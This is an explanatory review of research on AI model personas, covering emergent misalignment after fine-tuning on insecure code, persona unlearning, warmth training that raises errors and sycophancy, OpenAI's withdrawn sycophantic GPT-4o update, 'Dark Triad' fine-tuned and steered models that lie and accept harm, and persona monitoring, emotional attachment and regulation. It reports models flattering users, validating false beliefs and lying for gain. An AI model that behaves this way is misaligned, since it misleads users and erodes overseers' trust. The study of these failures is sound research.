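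Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas in pretraining, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so strengthening that character makes the training examples more probable, but it also brings out the rest of the character's behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in aligned models and lowered it to close to normal in misaligned ones. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

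The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, which other features could produce. Several of the ten strongest features respond to sarcasm, which may help explain why the Qwen model trained to be sarcastic in *Side Effects of Character Training* also scored high on the misaligned constitution.

### How little it takes to reverse the change

Emergent misalignment was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, or 140 examples in total, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. The paper also gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on the same number of correct answers about health, which were unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

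On a wider set of questions, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 repair updates. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Data from another field seems to have restored the model's general character but left more of its habit of writing insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a little misalignment remained even after much more repair training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat replies. The model then appeared aligned on ordinary questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. If this figure covers all three training runs, it amounts to about ten answers in 2,400.

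Good data removed far less of the trait when it was mixed with the bad data in a single training run than when it came afterwards. When insecure code made up only a fifth of the mix, the model passed the ordinary test but gave misaligned answers to 22% of questions under the coding prompt. With either method, a test that doesn't resemble the original training can miss what remains of the trait.

Developers can also try to remove a persona that a model shows only on request. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, did this for five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating (making up facts), impolite, apathetic and evil. Their method, PACE, first finds a persona direction by subtracting average activations. It then trains the weights so that a prompt asking for the persona no longer moves the model far along that direction:

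$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;s_i^{t}-s_i^{c}+m\right)$$

For question $i$, $s_i^{t}$ is the position along the direction when the prompt asks for the unwanted persona, $s_i^{c}$ is the original model's position when the prompt asks for a desirable alternative, and $m$ is a margin. If these positions are 5 and 2 and the margin is 1, the loss is 4, and it reaches zero once the first position falls to 1. A second term keeps the rest of the activation close to the one for the desirable answer, so that the model still answers sensibly.

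On Llama-3.1-8B, PACE removed all visible sycophancy, impoliteness and apathy from replies to new questions, even though the prompt still asked for them. It also lowered the average score on four ability tests, including GSM8K, by 3 to 5 points. Some traces of the traits remained, because the score for suppressing sycophancy fell from 99.5 to 75.5 out of 100 when another model had five attempts at rewording each request. Li, Shi and colleagues tested PACE only on personas that a prompt calls up, not on ones that fine-tuning has made the default.

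### What easy repair means for a wanted trait

If 140 ordinary examples can remove a malicious character, a similar number might remove one that the developer wanted to keep. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o itself wrote the secure code used for the repair, so the repair trained the model to write much as it had before the harmful fine-tuning. A developer who made a chatbot sarcastic or anxious could accidentally do much the same thing by later fine-tuning it on an ordinary assistant's answers. If the model's weights are public, anyone able to fine-tune it could also remove the character deliberately.

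Further training probably doesn't weaken every trait equally. The malicious character conflicted with GPT-4o's earlier training in helpfulness and safety, and the repair may have needed so few examples because it only had to restore the effects of that training. A warm and helpful character agrees with such training, so ordinary data should weaken it less. Qwen's loving persona resisted contrary prompts much better than its misaligned one, which fits this idea. Researchers could test it directly by fine-tuning the released loving, sarcastic and misaligned models on the same few hundred correct answers about code or health, and measuring how much of each persona remains after every few updates.

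## Harm from manipulated personas, and what limits it

Emergent misalignment starts with plainly bad training data, such as insecure code, but data that looks kind can also do harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chat models to reply more warmly. All five then made more factual errors and agreed more often with users who were wrong.

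### A warm model makes more mistakes

The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes how researchers trained GPT-4o and four open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to sound warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing its content. They then used the rewritten replies for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To measure a text's warmth, they used GPT-2 to compute how much more likely the text is after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". People also rated the trained models' replies as warmer.

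The test questions had checkable answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% of them wrong, depending on the test, and warmth training raised the error rates by these amounts:

| Test | Subject | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medicine | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | general facts | 4.9 |

To average over models and tests, they fitted

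$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=0.4266\,w+\ldots$$

where $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $w$ is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original one, and the dots stand for a constant and the differences between models and tests. Warmth training therefore multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.53. A model that was wrong 20% of the time would now be wrong about 28% of the time. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with that average unless it refers to particular models or to the harder versions of the questions.

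In those versions, the user also expressed a feeling or a mistaken belief. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The harm is therefore greatest for people who are upset, who are among those a warm chatbot is supposed to help.

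Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and scored about the same on MMLU and GSM8K, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

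These controls are good evidence that the warm style caused the errors. However, Ibrahim and colleagues count validating language as part of warmth, and a model trained to validate people's feelings may learn to validate their beliefs as well. A friendly style without the validation might do less harm. They suggest training on replies that disagree kindly, such as those of skilled therapists, but they haven't tested this.

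Other personality changes also have drawbacks. Fitz and Romero (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, found that making models less conscientious lowered their scores on tests of truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy. Scores on MMLU fell too, so part of the decline may be a general loss of ability. A developer who wants a relaxed, spontaneous chatbot could easily overlook these declines.

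### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week by the company's count. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o intended to make ChatGPT's default personality "more intuitive and effective" (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

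OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest reply. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the honest reply gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. Each signal can look reasonable by itself, which fits OpenAI's remark that each change had seemed beneficial.

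OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and the users' response, and released it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem and changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. This is a rare case outside the laboratory of a developer using an instruction to counter a trait that came from training. The instruction seems to have helped, but OpenAI evidently didn't consider it enough. OpenAI published no figures for either version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

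The episode doesn't confirm that warmth itself causes sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It is closer to what Roe and colleagues' experiments with repeated DPO suggest, which is that training on preferences keeps strengthening a trait that people reward.

The safeguard against this kind of harm is to test a model's character before release. After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It published this account a week after the update, too early to report any results from the new tests. The results on warmth suggest that such tests should include questions that express both sadness and a false belief, because a model can pass MMLU, GSM8K and a test of refusals and still agree with a sad user's false belief.

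The test should also induce the persona with the same method that will be used in practice. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a persona that was safe when induced by prompting could be unsafe when induced by steering.

### Hostile personas

OpenAI could withdraw its update because it ran the model itself. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and anyone with enough computing power can train a new character into them.

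In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this to study the result. Psychologists use the name "Dark Triad" for narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), psychopathy (callousness and impulsive antisocial behaviour) and Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation). The researchers fine-tuned seven models toward these traits with very small datasets, then asked them about moral dilemmas and had them play a game in which they could gain by lying to another player. The table compares the unaltered models with those trained on all three traits.

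| Measure | Unaltered | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts harm that no greater benefit justifies | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Accepts harm that brings a greater benefit | 49.6% | 71.9% |
| Selfish lies, out of three opportunities | 1.03 | 1.44 |

The training changed answers to questions quite unlike the training data, which is the main reason for concern. Models trained on narcissism or psychopathy still scored highest on Machiavellianism, so the training seems to have produced a generally antisocial character rather than the specific trait. The dark models also varied widely in how often they accepted unjustified harm, with a standard deviation of 22 points. All the answers were numbers or choices between two options, and a model that accepts harm in a dilemma won't necessarily manipulate a user in conversation.

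Steering can produce a similar change without training. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, strengthened a few internal features of Llama-3.3-70B and gave it twelve everyday situations, scoring its choices from 1 (considerate) to 5 (dark). The average rose from 1.38 to 2.15. They report a Cohen's $d$ of 10.62, which is enormous, but they compared the change only with the variation between five runs of the same model:

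$$d=\frac{2.15-1.38}{0.073}\approx 10.6$$

The model moved about a fifth of the way along the scale. A prompt describing a Machiavellian character moved it to 4.83, nearly the end.

Berg and Lulla's main conclusion is that steering made the model more exploitative but no more deceptive. The evidence that it became no more deceptive is weak. One action they count as exploitation is letting someone's mistake continue because it is useful. Many people would call that deceptive, and steering raised the model's willingness to do it from 2.0 to 3.6. In a game similar to the one Lulla and colleagues used, steering didn't change how often the model lied, but neither did the Machiavellian prompt, so the game may be unable to detect dishonesty in this model. The fine-tuned models lied more often, so it would be unwise to assume that a hostile persona will stay honest.

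Part of the effect on moral dilemmas may also come from steering itself, whatever the direction. The model accepted unjustified harm in 20% of cases before steering and 48% after. When Berg and Lulla steered in the opposite, supposedly kinder direction, the figure rose to 40%.

A hostile persona can also harm people it only talks about. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, prompted three models to be high or low in each of six traits, then gave them the ambiguous questions from BBQ, the stereotype test that Handa and colleagues also used. The correct answer is always that the text doesn't say. The bias score is

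$$S=(1-\text{acc})\left(\frac{2n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{answered}}}-1\right)$$

where acc is the share of correct answers, $n_{\text{answered}}$ is the number of times the model chose a person or group instead, and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is how many of those choices matched the stereotype. If a model is right 90% of the time and follows the stereotype in 80% of its other answers, it scores 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%.

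Low agreeableness raised the score most in all three models, from 1.5% to 6.4% in Llama-3.1-70B, from 1.6% to 3.4% in GPT-4o-mini and from about zero to 1.9% in Qwen2.5-72B. These are small changes on a scale that runs to 100%. High agreeableness lowered the score slightly in two models and left the third about the same. Handa and colleagues, however, found a large increase in stereotyped answers when they fine-tuned a model to be agreeable, so the training data may matter more than the trait. The researchers also report that adjusting agreeableness and some other traits can make text less toxic but can bring unwanted flattery.

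### Screening, monitoring and restricting access

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can screen their data. Lulla and colleagues tested this unintentionally when OpenAI's usage policies forced them to drop 20 of the 64 statements in one dataset for the GPT models. They still report that the dark traits increased in all the models they trained, so removing the most objectionable third of one dataset evidently wasn't enough to prevent the increase.

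Screening also can't catch a trait that leaves no visible trace in the text, such as the preferences that Yanagisawa and colleagues' models picked up from number sequences. The team's penalty on early change during training worked better against such traits. But an imperfect filter can still be useful, since OpenAI's researchers saw clear misalignment only when a sizeable share of the training data was bad.

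Monitoring a model's internal trait directions could give an earlier warning. In the same experiments, the "toxic persona" feature was already more active in models that still passed the behavioural test. But the monitor has to track the right features. Berg and Lulla compared features found by searching for words like "narcissistic" with features that were more active in the model's dark replies than in its kind ones. Strengthening the word-search features raised the model's self-rated darkness from 2.56 to 2.96 on a five-point questionnaire but didn't make its choices darker. This evidence is indirect because it comes from steering rather than monitoring, but a monitor built on the word-search features might track only how a model describes itself.

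A developer can also act on what it detects, for example with activation capping, which made harmful replies much rarer in Lu and colleagues' tests. Monitoring and capping protect against harmful prompts and accidental changes in a model that the developer runs. They don't help against an outsider who has the weights, because that person can run the model without these safeguards.

Withholding a model's weights prevents outsiders from editing its activations, but they can still change its character by fine-tuning it. Six of the seven models that Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned had closed weights, and OpenAI and Google let customers train these models through a paid service. To limit this, the companies would also have to screen the training data and test the resulting models. None of these experiments measures how much misuse a company prevents by keeping its weights private. Keeping them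 private also hinders safety research, because most of the work on personality neurons, steering and activation capping used open models.

### Emotional attachment

A persona can affect users even when all its answers are accurate. The strongest evidence comes from two randomised trials by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They built a steering vector for "relationship-seeking", which covers humour, talk about the model's own feelings and experiences, and signs of interest in the user as a friend. They added the vector to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths $\lambda$, from −1 to +1, producing versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They preferred steering to prompting partly because participants would find it harder to remove the trait through conversation.

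In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table shows how ratings of the relationship-seeking versions differed from those of the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
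| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

Because the versions differed only in the vector, the trial isolates the persona's effect much better than comparing two chatbots would. A separate test with 297 people found that the vector didn't make the replies noticeably less coherent. However, the table compares warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so the difference from an ordinary chatbot is probably smaller. The trial also can't show which part of the persona had the effect. Claims of lived experience might matter more than humour, for example.

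The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, and it grew faster for the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that it affects one more person for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or one more for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional subjects.

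The researchers call this pattern a sign of dependency, which may be too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sorry that something is ending without depending on it. The only behavioural measure gave a weaker result. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did, with no significant difference on average between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

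In a trial with participants from the general population, using a relationship-seeking language model for four weeks did not measurably help or harm their emotional or social health. The trial can't rule out harm to vulnerable people or from longer use.

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate strength of warmth, $\lambda=0.5$, and fell at the highest. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so commercial chatbots were already fairly close to the peak. Users' short-term ratings would push developers further toward it, because people rate a relationship-seeking model highest when it is new to them. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

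### Persuasion matched to personality

A chatbot might have more influence if it adapted to each user's personality. Most experiments on this idea match the message to the reader without changing the model's persona. The best-known positive result, cited in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), comes from Matz and colleagues. GPT-3 wrote advertisements for people high or low in particular Big Five traits, and participants found an advertisement more persuasive when it matched their profile. They also said they would pay \$117 more for a trip to Rome, but the survey did not require them to spend the money.

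Other results are weaker. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which advertisements tailored to openness improved people's attitudes and intention to buy, but advertisements tailored to neuroticism did not. In another study, people found political advertisements slightly more persuasive when they were matched to personality, though finding an advertisement persuasive is not the same as changing one's opinion.

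Larger political experiments found little or no benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine demographic and political facts about each recipient, and its tailored messages were no more effective on average than a good generic one. But the experiment didn't test matching by personality. Neither did the debates in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which also used demographic and political facts. GPT-4 had a larger advantage over human debaters when it had these facts about its opponent, and without them its advantage wasn't statistically significant.

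The case for personality matching therefore rests on a few studies of advertisements, with mixed results. None of these experiments gave a chatbot a personality chosen to suit the user, so they can't show whether that would make it more persuasive. Kirk and colleagues tested a related kind of personalisation by letting some models remember earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on how much they liked the model or how attached they became to it. A single, moderately warm persona may influence people about as much as one matched to each user.

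### Legal rules

The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation in general and has no separate rule for personality. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The same article bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

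A persona designed to cheat lonely people out of their savings would probably meet these conditions. The personas in the experiments above fit less well. A developer who trains a model to be warm and accidentally makes it less accurate hasn't used a purposefully manipulative technique. A relationship-seeking model that claims to have lived a human life is closer to deception. But a court would still need evidence of significant harm, and Kirk and colleagues found no average effect on wellbeing.

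China regulates such personas more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures took effect on 15 July and, according to the legal journal Just Security, cover services for the Chinese public that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that sustain an emotional interaction. A provider can therefore fall under the rules because of the persona it offers, even if no one has shown that the persona does harm.

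According to summaries by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them, and Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave the conversation. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the duty to identify risks may matter more than the duty to provide an exit, because their participants could stop at any time and still showed attachment in how they felt about stopping.

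The measures exempt ordinary customer service and question-answering tools, so they may not cover general-purpose chatbots that people use for companionship. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. If people in China behave similarly, the measures' reach will depend largely on whether regulators treat a general chatbot with a warm persona as a companion or as a tool.
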